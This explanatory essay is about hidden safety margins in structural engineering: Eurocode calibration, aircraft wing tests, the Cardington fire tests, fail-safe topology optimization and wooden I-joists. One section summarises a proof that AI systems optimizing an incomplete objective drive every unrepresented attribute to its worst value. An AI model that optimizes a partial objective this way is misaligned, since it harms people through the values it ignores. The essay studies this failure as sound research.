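| Quantity from advanced models | Design value | Failure probability | Added factor needed | Design value with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity pressure | 80% | × 1.08 | 1.01 | 81% |
| Exposure coefficient | 84% | × 3.05 | 1.19 | 95% |
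| Force coefficient | 92% | × 1.50 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Structural factor | 100% | × 0.80 | 0.97 | 97% |
| All four | 62% | × 4.22 | 1.20 | 70% |

A better model makes structures safer in one way and less safe in another. It makes fewer large errors, so fewer structures end up badly under-designed, but it also removes the code's habitual overstatement of the load, which makes every structure weaker. The Eurocode overstates velocity pressure and the exposure coefficient, shown in the first two rows, to the same degree, with true values averaging 80 percent of the code's. For velocity pressure, the advanced model reduces the spread of the errors from 30 percent to 10, which nearly makes up for the lost strength. For the exposure coefficient, the spread falls only from 15 percent to 5, and failures become three times as likely. The Eurocode does not overstate the structural factor, so a better model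 of it only makes structures safer.

With all four replacements, the average annual failure probability rises from 3 in 100,000 to nearly 13 in 100,000. An engineer might well expect it to fall, because every part of the calculation has become more accurate. An added factor of 1.20 raises the wind factor from 1.5 to 1.8 and returns the average failure probability to its old level.

### Why most of the saving was legitimate

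Even with the added factor, the average design value is 30 percent below the Eurocode's, so about four-fifths of the original 38 percent reduction remains. Structures can be weaker on average and equally safe because the code distributes strength badly. A wind map gives a whole zone one value, which is too high for a sheltered site and too low for an exposed one. Site measurements let engineers strengthen the exposed building and lighten the sheltered one.

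A few weak buildings account for most of the expected failures, so the average failure probability of the Eurocode designs corresponds to a reliability index (β) of only 4.01, even though their average β was 4.39. Strengthening those few buildings therefore makes up for removing a good deal of unneeded strength from the others.

Teichgräber and colleagues expect a 30 percent lower design value to save less than 30 percent of the steel or concrete, for two reasons. First, the relation between strength and material depends on the part. A tension rod that needs 30 percent less strength can have a cross-section 30 percent smaller, but a beam's bending strength is not simply proportional to its material. Second, limits on sway or deflection may keep a structure heavier than the strength check requires.

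The size of the added factor depends on estimates of the models' errors, many of which are judgments. For the standard code, the researchers started with estimates by the wind engineer Alan Davenport. They checked his estimate for velocity pressure against records from 265 German weather stations, where true values averaged 82 percent of the code's. The spread in the records was 36 percent, but the researchers used 30, the top of Davenport's range. A larger spread would have made the Eurocode designs look less safe and the advanced models better by comparison. Measurements on a model of a tall building supported his range for the force coefficient. For the other two quantities, they had only his estimates.

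The errors of the advanced models are even harder to establish, because no better model exists to compare them with. Comparing wind-tunnel results for a simple rectangular building with measurements on the real one gave a spread of 15 percent for the force coefficient. Published work on terrain roughness implied about 2 percent for the exposure coefficient, which the researchers raised to 5 percent to allow for the formula's uncertainty. They found no data for the structural factor and assumed 10 percent. The exposure coefficient accounts for the largest increase in failures in the table, though the evidence for its error is among the weakest.

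The researchers argue that errors in the assumed winds and materials largely cancel because the same assumptions apply to both sets of designs, which is reasonable for a comparison. Errors in the estimated accuracy of the models do not cancel, and the researchers acknowledge that the result is sensitive to them. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the figure of 1.20, and a different wind model would require a new factor.

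### Existing bridges

The same improvement in modeling can be safer for an old structure than for a new one. Teichgräber and Straub (2022), in *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures*, simulated 10,000 bridges under road traffic. True traffic loads were on average about 70 percent of the Eurocode's values. Designing new bridges with a detailed traffic simulation instead of the Eurocode's loads raised the average annual failure probability from 4.9 to 31 in 100 million.

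Raising the traffic load by 30 percent on the bridges designed to the Eurocode increased their average failure probability to 11 in a million. An engineer reassessing such a bridge would accept it if the simulated load, including the growth in traffic, was no higher than the load in the original design. The 68.8 percent of bridges that met this condition had an average failure probability of 1.7 in 100 million, lower than that of the whole population before traffic grew.

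An engineer can reduce the strength of a new design until it only just meets the calculated demand, which removes all the hidden safety. An existing bridge already has its strength, and the engineer accepts it only if that strength is sufficient. Most accepted bridges have more than enough, so they keep part of their hidden safety.

This result fails if the new model is hardly more accurate than the old one, because reassessment then removes the overstatement without reducing the errors much. This happened in the simulation when the spread of the advanced model's errors exceeded about 18 percent. Teichgräber and Straub had assumed 10 percent, partly on their own judgment. The 30 percent growth in traffic was hypothetical, and the very low probabilities leave out several uncertainties, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other. The researchers also varied only one assumption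 at a time, and several unfavorable assumptions together could give a worse result.

### How uneven the Eurocodes' safety is

A code can come close to its target on average and still leave individual structures with very different levels of safety. Köhler and colleagues calculated β for 810 design situations under the second generation of the Eurocodes, using each of the three rules for combining loads that countries must choose from. The averages were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, against a target of 3.8 over 50 years. Under the first rule, individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so the probability of failure ranged from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000 among structures that all pass the same check.

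Much of this unevenness comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture, even though their uncertainties differ. When the researchers gave each its own factor, the best fit was 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. A structure that carries mostly its own weight probably has strength to spare, while a light roof under heavy snow may have much less than one would expect from its safety factor.

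*Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports a more favorable average reliability, generally above the target, but it too finds a large scatter and a non-negligible share of design situations that fall short. The disagreement about averages is a reason not to read much into any one value of β, since each depends on assumptions about loads and materials. Köhler and colleagues, for example, put the average bias in wind loads at only about 3 percent, far below the overstatement in the wind study that Köhler had co-written a year earlier. They also note that nobody has reported more failures in countries that chose the less cautious rules, after roughly twenty years of use. That is reassuring about ordinary buildings, but failures are so rare that a substantial difference might not show up in twenty years.

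Committees are still discussing what the new target should be, according to *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025). Meanwhile, Annex A of the revised Eurocode for concrete, the subject of *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026), now gives engineers a method for adjusting the factors on the strength side. Before lowering a factor, an engineer should find out which calculation methods were assumed when the original value was set.

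### Breaking wings

Aircraft makers can measure strength directly by testing a complete airframe. The structure must hold ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds, according to Seattle Times reporter Dominic Gates. On January 14, 1995, Boeing loaded the wings of the original 777 past this point until they snapped. They broke at 1.54 times limit load, according to both Gates and the caption to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. The margin was therefore 0.04 times limit load, or just under 3 percent of the required strength. Aviation Week reported that the wings bent about 25 feet and broke where engineers had forecast.

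The wings of an Airbus A380 broke slightly below their target load in a static test on February 14, 2006. FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* gives the load as 1.45 times limit load, though it misdates the test by a month. That figure agrees with other early reports that the rupture came about 3 percent short of the target, which was 1.5 times limit load. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked at once, between the engines, with their tips more than 24 feet above their resting position.

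Airbus expected the lack of margin. Its head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said that computer calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" after a weight-saving program, according to remarks from Flight International quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006). The calculations used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and works out the stress in each. They predicted the breaking load to within about 3 percent, but with no margin, an error of that size was enough to fail the test. Airbus strengthened wings it had already built and redesigned some components for later ones, Max Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International. It did not plan to repeat the test.

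These results suggest that modern calculations of wing strength contain very little hidden safety. If these calculations had seriously understated the wings' strength, the wings would have broken well above 1.5 times the limit load. The tests cannot show whether the limit load itself is too high, because the test engineers apply whatever load the calculation specifies. Testing one new airframe also cannot show how much strength varies between aircraft or declines with age.

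Engineers learn even less about the margin when a test stops at ultimate load. Boeing loaded the 787's wings to 1.5 times limit load, then gradually released the load, because breaking composite wings could release harmful fibers into the air. The test showed that the wings met the requirement, but not at what load they would break.

Testing a complete structure can also expose unexpected weaknesses. In September 2019 Boeing was bending the wings of the 777X upward by more than 28 feet when the fuselage failed at 1.48 times limit load. The aluminum skin buckled along the bottom, just behind the wing. An engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration told Gates that Boeing could reinforce the weak area and use its measurements to prove by analysis that the repair was sufficient. That is reasonable for a shortfall of 1 percent, if the analysis accounts for the buckling it previously missed.

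### Burning a whole building

Fire tests at Cardington, near Bedford in England, showed a large reserve of strength that the usual calculations missed. Furnaces are too small for a building, so engineers traditionally heated single beams and columns and based the fire rules on the results. In the 1990s the Building Research Establishment, now BRE, built an eight-story office building inside a large hangar, with steel beams supporting concrete floors. British Steel carried out four fire tests in it between 1995 and 1997, and BRE did two more. Steel loses most of its strength well below 1,000°C. The beams had no fire protection and reached up to 1,100°C, yet the structure did not collapse, according to SteelConstruction.info's *Cardington fire test data*.

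BRE built one of its fires in a corner office from 40 kilograms of timber per square meter of floor. The fire soon ran short of oxygen and smoldered behind the double glazing until firefighters removed two panes. It then flared up, and the bare steel exceeded 900°C. The floor above sagged 270 millimeters but held. The unbroken windows had been limiting the fire, a protection that a structural calculation would leave out.

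A later test came closer to the building's limit. New Steel Construction's *Experimental behaviour of a steel structure under natural fire* reports that a team of European researchers loaded a floor with sandbags until their calculations predicted that part of it would collapse in a fire. The steel reached 1,087°C and the floor sagged by about 1.2 meters without collapsing. The fire was slightly hotter than the team had predicted, so the extra margin of safety must have come from how the structure responded.

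In a fire, a floor can carry load in a way that a single beam in a furnace cannot. As the hot beams weaken, the concrete slab sags like a hammock, and the steel mesh inside it pulls tight and transfers the load to the cooler structure around the edge. Engineers call this tensile membrane action. The mesh at Cardington was there to control cracking in the concrete, and its contribution in a fire is an example of unwritten protection.

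The reserve had limits that matter to designers. In the first six tests, the floors carried only a third of the design load for people and furniture, which BRE considered realistic for an office. In the later test they carried 56 percent of that design load. Fireproofing also covered the columns. BRE had planned to leave them bare in its corner test, but decided against it after columns were crushed locally in an earlier British Steel test. In the later test, spray-on fireproofing covered the columns and the beams connected to them.

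After 54 minutes, the later floor had also cracked badly enough to lose its integrity, meaning it could no longer reliably keep flames and hot gas from passing through. It sagged most along a line where sheets of mesh overlapped without a proper connection, and the slab behaved there as if it had no reinforcement. An engineer who leaves the inner beams without fire protection because of the Cardington tests is therefore relying on the mesh, its overlaps and the protected edges, and must treat them as part of the fire protection.

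### Dangers without a probability

Advocates of probabilistic design want failure probability to replace the safety factor as the measure of safety. Load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, which makes the classic case for the change, argues that no single value of this ratio has engineering significance beyond marking the middle of a range. For the rod with a median strength of 177 and a median load of 66, increasing the load's spread from 20 to 30 percent would leave the ratio of the medians unchanged but raise the annual failure probability from about 5 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. Engineers can also use probabilities to compare a structure that has several ways to carry a load with one that has only one, which they cannot do with a safety factor for each part.

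The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has given the main argument for keeping safety factors. His *Safe Design* (2006) lists five things they traditionally cover: loads higher than expected, materials worse than expected, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can describe the first two with probabilities, at least in principle. The other three concern mistakes in the calculation or the theory behind it, and a calculation cannot reliably include the chance that it is wrong. This list is broader than the one from the NASA engineers who excluded design mistakes from the purposes of the aircraft factor.

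Even variation in material strength is hard to account for, because failure depends on extremely weak samples that testers seldom see. For a material with an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, fit ordinary test results about equally well. But the chance of a strength below 60 is about 1.5 in a million under the gamma curve, more than seven times the chance under the lognormal. Without a vast number of tests, the engineer's choice between them is largely arbitrary.

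Hansson gives the example of a ship that its builder has shown to be practically unsinkable. An economic analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for every life they could be expected to save, and should therefore be left out. Hansson replies that a good engineer should still include them, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The example is persuasive for lifeboats, but the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, and it provides no way to decide how large a safety factor should be.

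Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for guarding against dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability.

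Their argument implies that the recalibrated wind designs are as safe as the old ones only against the hazards included in the calculation. The added factor of 1.20 restores the calculated safety against variations in wind, materials and permanent loads. But surplus strength also helps against hazards outside the calculation, such as a drafting mistake or an unforeseen load, and a structure with a 30 percent lower design value has less of it. Teichgräber and colleagues note that reliability calculations typically leave out human error.

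Keeping every overstated load is a poor way to protect against unforeseen problems, because it adds the most strength where the code overstates loads the most. Vrouwenvelder (2014) treats reliability analysis, robustness and quality assurance as separate tools for achieving safety. Robust design limits the damage when one part fails, whatever the cause, and independent checking can catch a mistake before construction. An engineer who removes hidden safety can use both to replace some of the lost protection, though nobody can calculate exactly how much.

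## Predicting which protections an optimizer removes

Once engineers know how much spare strength a design has, they can ask what will happen to that spare strength when someone improves the design. An optimizer is any process, human or automatic, that searches for the design that minimizes or maximizes a written quantity, called the objective, while meeting written conditions, called constraints. Both a team cutting costs from a parts list and a program that minimizes weight are optimizers.

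If the objective is to minimize weight and the only constraint is strength, the optimizer will thin the bracket with 4 kilonewtons of margin until no margin is left. It will remove the extra metal whether somebody added it after an accident or it is there by chance. In general, an optimizer removes spare capacity when doing so improves the objective and violates no constraint.

### An example with two hazards

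Suppose a design has a fixed amount of protection, such as a certain weight of steel, to divide between two hazards. The first hazard gets a share r1 and the second gets r2, with r1 + r2 = 1. Each hazard has a weight that combines how often it strikes with how much harm it does, 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Doubling the protection against a hazard halves the expected loss from it:

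true loss = 0.09/r1 + 0.01/r2

The traditional design splits protection evenly between two hazards, and nobody remembers why. Its true loss is 0.20, with 0.18 from the first hazard and 0.02 from the second. The written objective leaves out the second hazard, so it counts only 0.18. The table shows what happens as an optimizer moves protection toward the first hazard.

| r1 | r2 | Written loss | True loss |
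|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.59 |

At r1 = 0.98 the written loss is about half what it was, while the true loss has nearly tripled. If the search continues, the written loss approaches 0.09 and the true loss grows without limit.

With both hazards in the objective, the search stops at r1 = 0.75, where 0.09/r1² equals 0.01/r2² and moving a little protection either way would lose as much as it gained. The loss is then 0.16, a fifth less than with the traditional split. The old design devoted twice as much protection to the rarer hazard as it should have, so copying it exactly would keep the extra loss.

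Even with the incomplete objective, the changed design is better than the old one until r1 reaches 0.90, so early improvements in service do not show that the objective is complete. Nearly all the damage occurs as r1 rises from 0.90 to 0.98, which reduces the written loss by only 0.008. An engineer who suspects that the objective is missing something therefore loses very little by stopping early.

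A rough constraint would also be enough, so an engineer who knows about the second hazard but cannot estimate its weight can still write a useful rule. If the rules required r2 to be at least 0.10, the optimizer would end at a true loss of 0.20, no worse than the traditional design. Any minimum between 0.10 and 0.50 would do better.

### Firebreaks where the sparks usually fall

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied this kind of trade-off in a model forest. Each square of a 32 by 32 grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark falls on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterward.

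If the trees stand at random, the yield rises with planting density only up to a critical point. Beyond it, most of the trees join into one cluster that a single spark can burn, and the yield falls toward zero. Arranging the empty squares as firebreaks raises yields above 0.9. Every empty square takes the place of a tree, so the best layouts have many small cells where sparks usually fall and a few large cells where they seldom do.

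Such a forest withstands the expected sparks well but is extremely sensitive to anything else. If sparks start falling evenly across the grid, they often hit the large cells, and large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas an extra tree in a random forest makes almost no difference. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly guard against such flaws by accepting less than the peak yield. An optimizer given only the usual pattern of sparks would remove this margin by planting more trees.

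The model is very simple, and Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not realistically represent any specific system. It also does not support relying on tradition in every case. Its designers learn the pattern of sparks from past fires, much as an established design gets its protections from past failures, and the protections in either case can be badly placed when the hazards change.

### When an incomplete objective must do harm

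Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete objectives. They were concerned with AI systems that pursue only part of what their users want, but the mathematics applies to any optimizer that meets their assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes draw on a shared resource. At its limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another.
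- The objective covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The search continues until the objective is as high as it can go, or rises forever if it has no maximum.

Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the objective, and get a better score, so the search would not have finished.

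The lowest value may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome must be bad. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states that people value at or above any given level must form a closed and bounded set.) This condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must have a low enough minimum. Complete optimization then leaves people below any level of well-being they name, whichever attributes the objective includes.

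The two-hazard example behaves this way because the loss from the second hazard has no upper limit. The theorem shows where an unchecked search is heading, but not how soon it will do harm. Real engineering projects also often break the theorem's assumptions. Programs stop after a fixed number of steps, reviewers reject odd designs, and a strength requirement keeps some attributes from falling very far. The proof also does not apply to protections that use no shared resource. For example, if rounding a corner adds no weight or cost, making it sharp again frees nothing for other uses.

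Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to forbid any change to the attributes missing from the objective, so that every improvement in the score is real. In the two-hazard example, this would hold r2 at 0.50 and leave nothing to improve. As they admit, this remedy is also hard to apply when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown.

The other remedy is to change the objective during the work. If the optimizer wastes no resources, a small step is certain to help as long as the objective contains the attributes that currently gain most from a little more of the resource. At the even split, extra protection reduces the loss at a rate of 0.36 for the first hazard and 0.04 for the second, so an objective with only the first hazard is sufficient there. At r1 = 0.75 both rates are 0.16, and the optimizer should stop. Finding that point requires an estimate for the second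 hazard, which is impossible to make if the protection against it has not been identified.

### Why the stiffest structure has no spare load path

Topology optimization is a computer method that decides where to place material in a given space. It usually minimizes compliance, which measures how far a structure gives way under its load. The program divides the space into small elements and gives each a density ρe between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In the form that Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026), in *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, use as their starting point, the problem is:

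minimize c = fᵀu

subject to K(ρ)u = f, V(ρ) = V0, and 0 ≤ ρe ≤ 1 for every element

Here f is the list of loads, u the displacements they cause, and K the structure's stiffness, so the first condition is an ordinary finite element analysis. V0 is the amount of material allowed. In the usual method, an element's stiffness is roughly proportional to the cube of its density. A half-dense element therefore uses half the material of a solid element but provides only about an eighth of its stiffness, which pushes the search toward elements that are either solid or empty.

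An optimizer can remove redundancy, as an example with three steel rods shows. The rods hang from a ceiling and meet at a joint, the middle one vertical and the outer two at 45 degrees. When a force pushes the joint sideways, one outer rod stretches and the other shortens by the same amount, so the joint moves horizontally and the middle rod's length hardly changes. The middle rod carries no force and adds nothing to the stiffness, so a program minimizing compliance moves all its steel to the outer rods. If one outer rod then breaks, the other cannot hold the joint in place alone, but it could have done so together with the middle rod.

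Larger trusses show the same pattern. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2025) note in *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* that trusses optimized for a single steady load are commonly statically determinate, meaning they have no spare members. An optimizer can keep a second load path if it also helps carry a load in the calculation, but the calculation does not include the path's value after an accident.

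Compliance also leaves out buckling, in which a slender part under compression suddenly bends sideways. A strut's stiffness along its length depends on its cross-sectional area, so one solid rod and ten thin ones with the same total area have the same compliance. But a round rod's buckling load is proportional to the square of its area, so each thin rod buckles at a hundredth of the solid rod's load, and all ten together buckle at a tenth of it.

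Engineers can add buckling to the optimization problem, as *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025) does for trusses. It treats the shape of the finished truss as random, because real structures deviate from their drawings, and optimizes for a high average buckling load with little variation.

Stiffness is also a poor substitute for shock resistance. *Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification* (2026) tests a frame optimized for stiffness under a steady load equivalent to the shock. Under the Navy's dynamic analysis, the frame's response exceeded the allowable value in all three directions, by a factor of 2.75 in the worst. The result shows that a design can score well on one objective and fail seriously on another. It does not prove that optimization removed a protection, because a conventional frame might have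 failed as well.

### What a spare load path costs

A fail-safe structure can still do its job after losing a part. Jansen and colleagues brought this requirement into topology optimization in *Topology optimization of fail-safe structures using a simplified local damage model* (2014). Their program deletes a square patch of material, calculates the compliance of what is left, and repeats this for every possible position of the patch. It then minimizes the worst result:

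minimize the largest cj, subject to Kj(ρ)uj = f for every damage case j

When the loss of any one rod is included as a damage case, the best design gives all three rods the same thickness. With the same total amount of steel, the undamaged truss is 35 percent more flexible than the two-rod version, so matching the original stiffness would take 35 percent more steel. After losing an outer rod, the truss deflects 3.7 times as far as the intact two-rod version, but it still holds. Protection takes a lot of extra steel in this case because the third rod carries no load until another rod breaks.

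The construction cost of guarding against unforeseen damage depends heavily on how likely that damage is. Whiteside and colleagues report calculations by da Silva and others that give every member of a truss a "latent failure probability", a chance of failing for reasons outside the ordinary calculation, such as a construction error. A probability of 1 in 1,000 raised the construction cost of the best design by 2 percent, while a probability of 1 in 10 made it 3.77 times as high. The best trusses had redundancy only when the probability was large. If unforeseen failures are rare, thicker members may therefore be a better use of money than a spare load path, but nobody can measure the probability of such failures directly.

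Fail-safe optimization also takes much more computing, since every damage case needs its own analysis. Hamann and Kriegesmann estimated that a fail-safe design took an average of 5.1 hours and a plain one 0.33 hours on the same workstation. This was even with damage patches that did not overlap, which greatly reduces the number of cases and which Whiteside and colleagues trace to a 2016 refinement of the method. Hamann and Kriegesmann also trained a neural network to convert plain designs into fail-safe ones. After damage, the network's designs had a median compliance 96 percent lower than the plain designs but 85 percent higher than those from full fail-safe optimization.

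### Safe only against the damage on the list

A fail-safe optimizer protects a structure against the damage defined in its problem statement, but sometimes in a way that is useless in practice. Suppose a truss must survive the loss of any one member. Whiteside and colleagues describe a study by Kirby and others in which the theoretical best answer is the original truss with each bar split into a bundle of thin, nearly parallel bars. Losing one bar from a bundle of ten removes only a tenth of the bundle's strength. But a vehicle collision or a fire would destroy the whole bundle, and thin bars buckle easily. *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures* (Fairclough, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by defining damage as a region in which every member loses its strength.

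Bolted joints have a similar loophole. *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020) reports that, without a minimum spacing, an optimizer designing for the loss of one bolt places the bolts on top of each other in pairs. Each bolt then has a perfect substitute, but nobody could build the joint. Any fitter would take minimum hole spacing for granted, but here it had to be an explicit constraint. With that constraint, the fail-safe design for four bolts was slightly more flexible than the ordinary one but lost little stiffness when a bolt failed, whereas the ordinary design could be left with a single working bolt.

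The choice of damage cases matters too. *A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) optimizes a beam for its average compliance over 60 of the possible damage locations. The average was 380 over those 60 but 491 over all of them. Part of the gap may be because damage at those 60 was milder than at most locations, but an engineer who saw only the 380 figure would still overestimate the beam's safety.

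Hamann and Kriegesmann found the same weakness in designs from full fail-safe optimization. They retested these designs by removing whole load paths instead of square patches, and 247 of them, about 5 percent, did worse than the plain designs made without considering damage. In some of the 247, the removed member lay between two neighboring patches, so no single patch had removed it completely. In others, the damage was closer to the load than the optimization had allowed for.

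Adding more damage cases does not fix gaps in the analysis itself. When a member snaps, the structure overshoots its new resting position and briefly carries higher stresses, so a truss can pass a static calculation and still collapse. Whiteside and colleagues found that all current fail-safe optimization tools use static analysis, and that none of the tools that choose a structure's layout include local buckling.

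In elastic models, a structure may need more material to survive partial damage to a bar than to survive losing the bar completely. This is because the thin remnant of a nearly severed bar still stretches with the rest of the structure and exceeds its stress limit. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2026), in *Fail-safe optimization concerning partial damage*, show with a three-bar example that this anomaly disappears if the material can yield.

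Another approach makes a design less fragile without listing every possible accident. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to the objective for spots where a small change in material would have an unusually large effect. In one example, the design made without the penalty concentrated stress at a sharp inside corner, where an experienced designer would put a fillet. The penalty spread the stress over a larger area with only a moderate change in performance. Because the method considers small changes, it does not replace checking what happens when a whole member is lost.

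### A circuit without a clock

In ordinary digital electronics, a clock signal sets when the parts of a circuit read one another's outputs. The interval between ticks gives every signal time to settle, so small differences in speed between components don't cause errors. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that an optimizer produced without this protection.

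Thompson let the search use a 10 by 10 corner of a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, and a string of 1,800 bits determined its wiring. The program started with fifty random strings, loaded each into the real chip and scored it by how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred new strings from the better ones, with occasional random changes. Thompson deliberately provided no clock and imposed none of the usual rules of digital design, so the search could not have kept them.

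The program ran for two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, a task many people had thought impossible without a clock or outside components. The working part of the circuit used just 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which digital designers normally try to keep out of circuits.

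The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures during the search, centered on about 31°C. Its output for the higher tone was unsteady at 43.0°C, as was its output for the lower tone at 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

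The 1997 experiment tested this circuit only on a different region of the original chip, where the loss in performance was modest. It did not test the common claim that the circuit would work on only a single chip, though Thompson expected that problem. To reward tolerance directly, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with a range of voltages. He thought a general circuit might even be easier to evolve than a specialized one. If so, the original circuit lacked tolerance because the scoring did not reward it, rather than because the search had traded tolerance for efficiency.

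### A test for each protection

Two questions predict much of what an optimizer will do with a protection in an established design: whether the protection worsens any quantity in the objective, and whether any written objective or requirement rewards it. The table applies these questions to some familiar cases.

| Protection | Cost | Written reward | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket's extra 4 kilonewtons | Weight | None | Removed |
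| Spare load path | Material | Only damage cases, if any | Removed unless the damage cases cover it |
| Hidden safety from an overstated load | Material | The strength check | Kept until someone changes the load model |
| Steel mesh in the Cardington floors | Steel | Limits on cracking | Kept, but only as much as crack control needs |
| Air flowing over a compressor | None in the compressor's budget | None | Untouched by the search, but lost if the compressor goes elsewhere |

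An engineer can often answer both questions by deleting the feature from the computer model and rerunning the checks. If the score improves and every constraint still holds, an optimizer that can vary the feature will probably remove it. If a constraint fails, the optimizer will keep the feature, but usually only as much of it as the constraint requires, as with the strength of the A380's wing.

The mesh shows why it matters what a feature is rewarded for. A limit on cracking keeps the mesh in the slab, but if a designer finds another way to control cracks, the mesh loses its only written justification and is removed, along with the fire protection it provides. The record for a feature like this should therefore name both purposes.

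If deleting a feature affects neither the score nor whether the design meets its constraints, the feature's survival depends on how the optimizer searches. A program that starts from the old design and accepts only improvements will keep the feature. One that makes random changes may remove it by chance, and one that starts from an empty space or a random layout will include it only by chance.

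## How lighter floor joists lost fire endurance

Joists are the parallel beams that hold up a floor. American house builders traditionally used solid planks such as 2x10s, which are actually about 1.5 inches thick and 9.25 inches deep. Many builders now use wooden I-joists, in which a thin upright panel, the web, joins two thicker strips, the flanges. I-joists use less wood to meet the strength and stiffness requirements for floors, but a floor of bare I-joists collapses in a fire much sooner than one of solid joists.

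People rather than software optimized floor joists, over decades. *Fire Resistance of Floor Framing Members* (Zelinka, Bourne and colleagues, 2024) dates the I-joist to the 1920s, but reports that manufacturers did not commonly make it until the 1960s and that its market tripled during the 1980s. UL (2008), an American safety-testing organization, attributes the popularity of engineered wood products to their high stiffness for their weight. Fire was missing from the objective, like the second hazard in the two-hazard example. *Full-Scale Floor System Field and Laboratory Fire Experiments* (Kerber, Backstrom and colleagues, 2012) reports that US codes commonly require fire ratings for floors in commercial and multi-family buildings but not in single-family homes. Solid joists had given houses some fire endurance even without a required rating.

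### Why an I-joist needs less wood

When a floor sags under a load, the top of each joist shortens and the bottom stretches, while the wood halfway up does very little. An I-joist therefore has most of its wood at the top and bottom. A joist's bending stiffness is proportional to its second moment of area, I, which counts wood more heavily the farther it is from mid-depth. For a solid plank, I is the width times the cube of the depth, divided by 12. For an I-joist, the same formula applies to the full rectangle around the joist, minus the empty spaces on either side of the web. Two joists that UL tested had these values, with dimensions in inches:

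Solid 2x10: I = 1.5 × 9.125³ ÷ 12 ≈ 95

I-joist: I = (2.5 × 11.875³ − 2.125 × 8.875³) ÷ 12 ≈ 225

If the wood in both is equally stiff, the I-joist is about 2.4 times as stiff as the plank, with a fifth less wood in its cross-section. Builders can also place stiffer joists farther apart. In UL's 2008 test floors, the I-joists were 24 inches apart and the 2x10s were 16 inches apart, so the I-joist floor had slightly more than half as much wood in its joists as the 2x10 floor.

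The web directly contributes about a tenth of the I-joist's stiffness, but it also holds the flanges apart and makes them bend as one piece. Without it, the flanges bend separately as two shallow strips, with less than 1 percent of the joist's stiffness.

The web is also the part that burns through first. Wood chars at about 0.6 millimeters a minute, and a bare joist burns from both sides. After four minutes, a web 9.5 millimeters thick has lost half its thickness, while a 38-millimeter plank has lost only an eighth. When the web of an I-joist fails, the top flange has to carry the whole bending load, and the floor sags rapidly until it collapses. The abstract of *Comparative fire performance of traditional lumber and engineered wood joists* reports that I-joists generally fail when the web burns out.

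### The furnace tests

UL built 14-by-17-foot floors over a gas furnace that follows a standard fire curve, reaching 1,000°F after five minutes and 1,300°F after ten. The floors in the table had no ceiling under them, like the floor above an unfinished basement.

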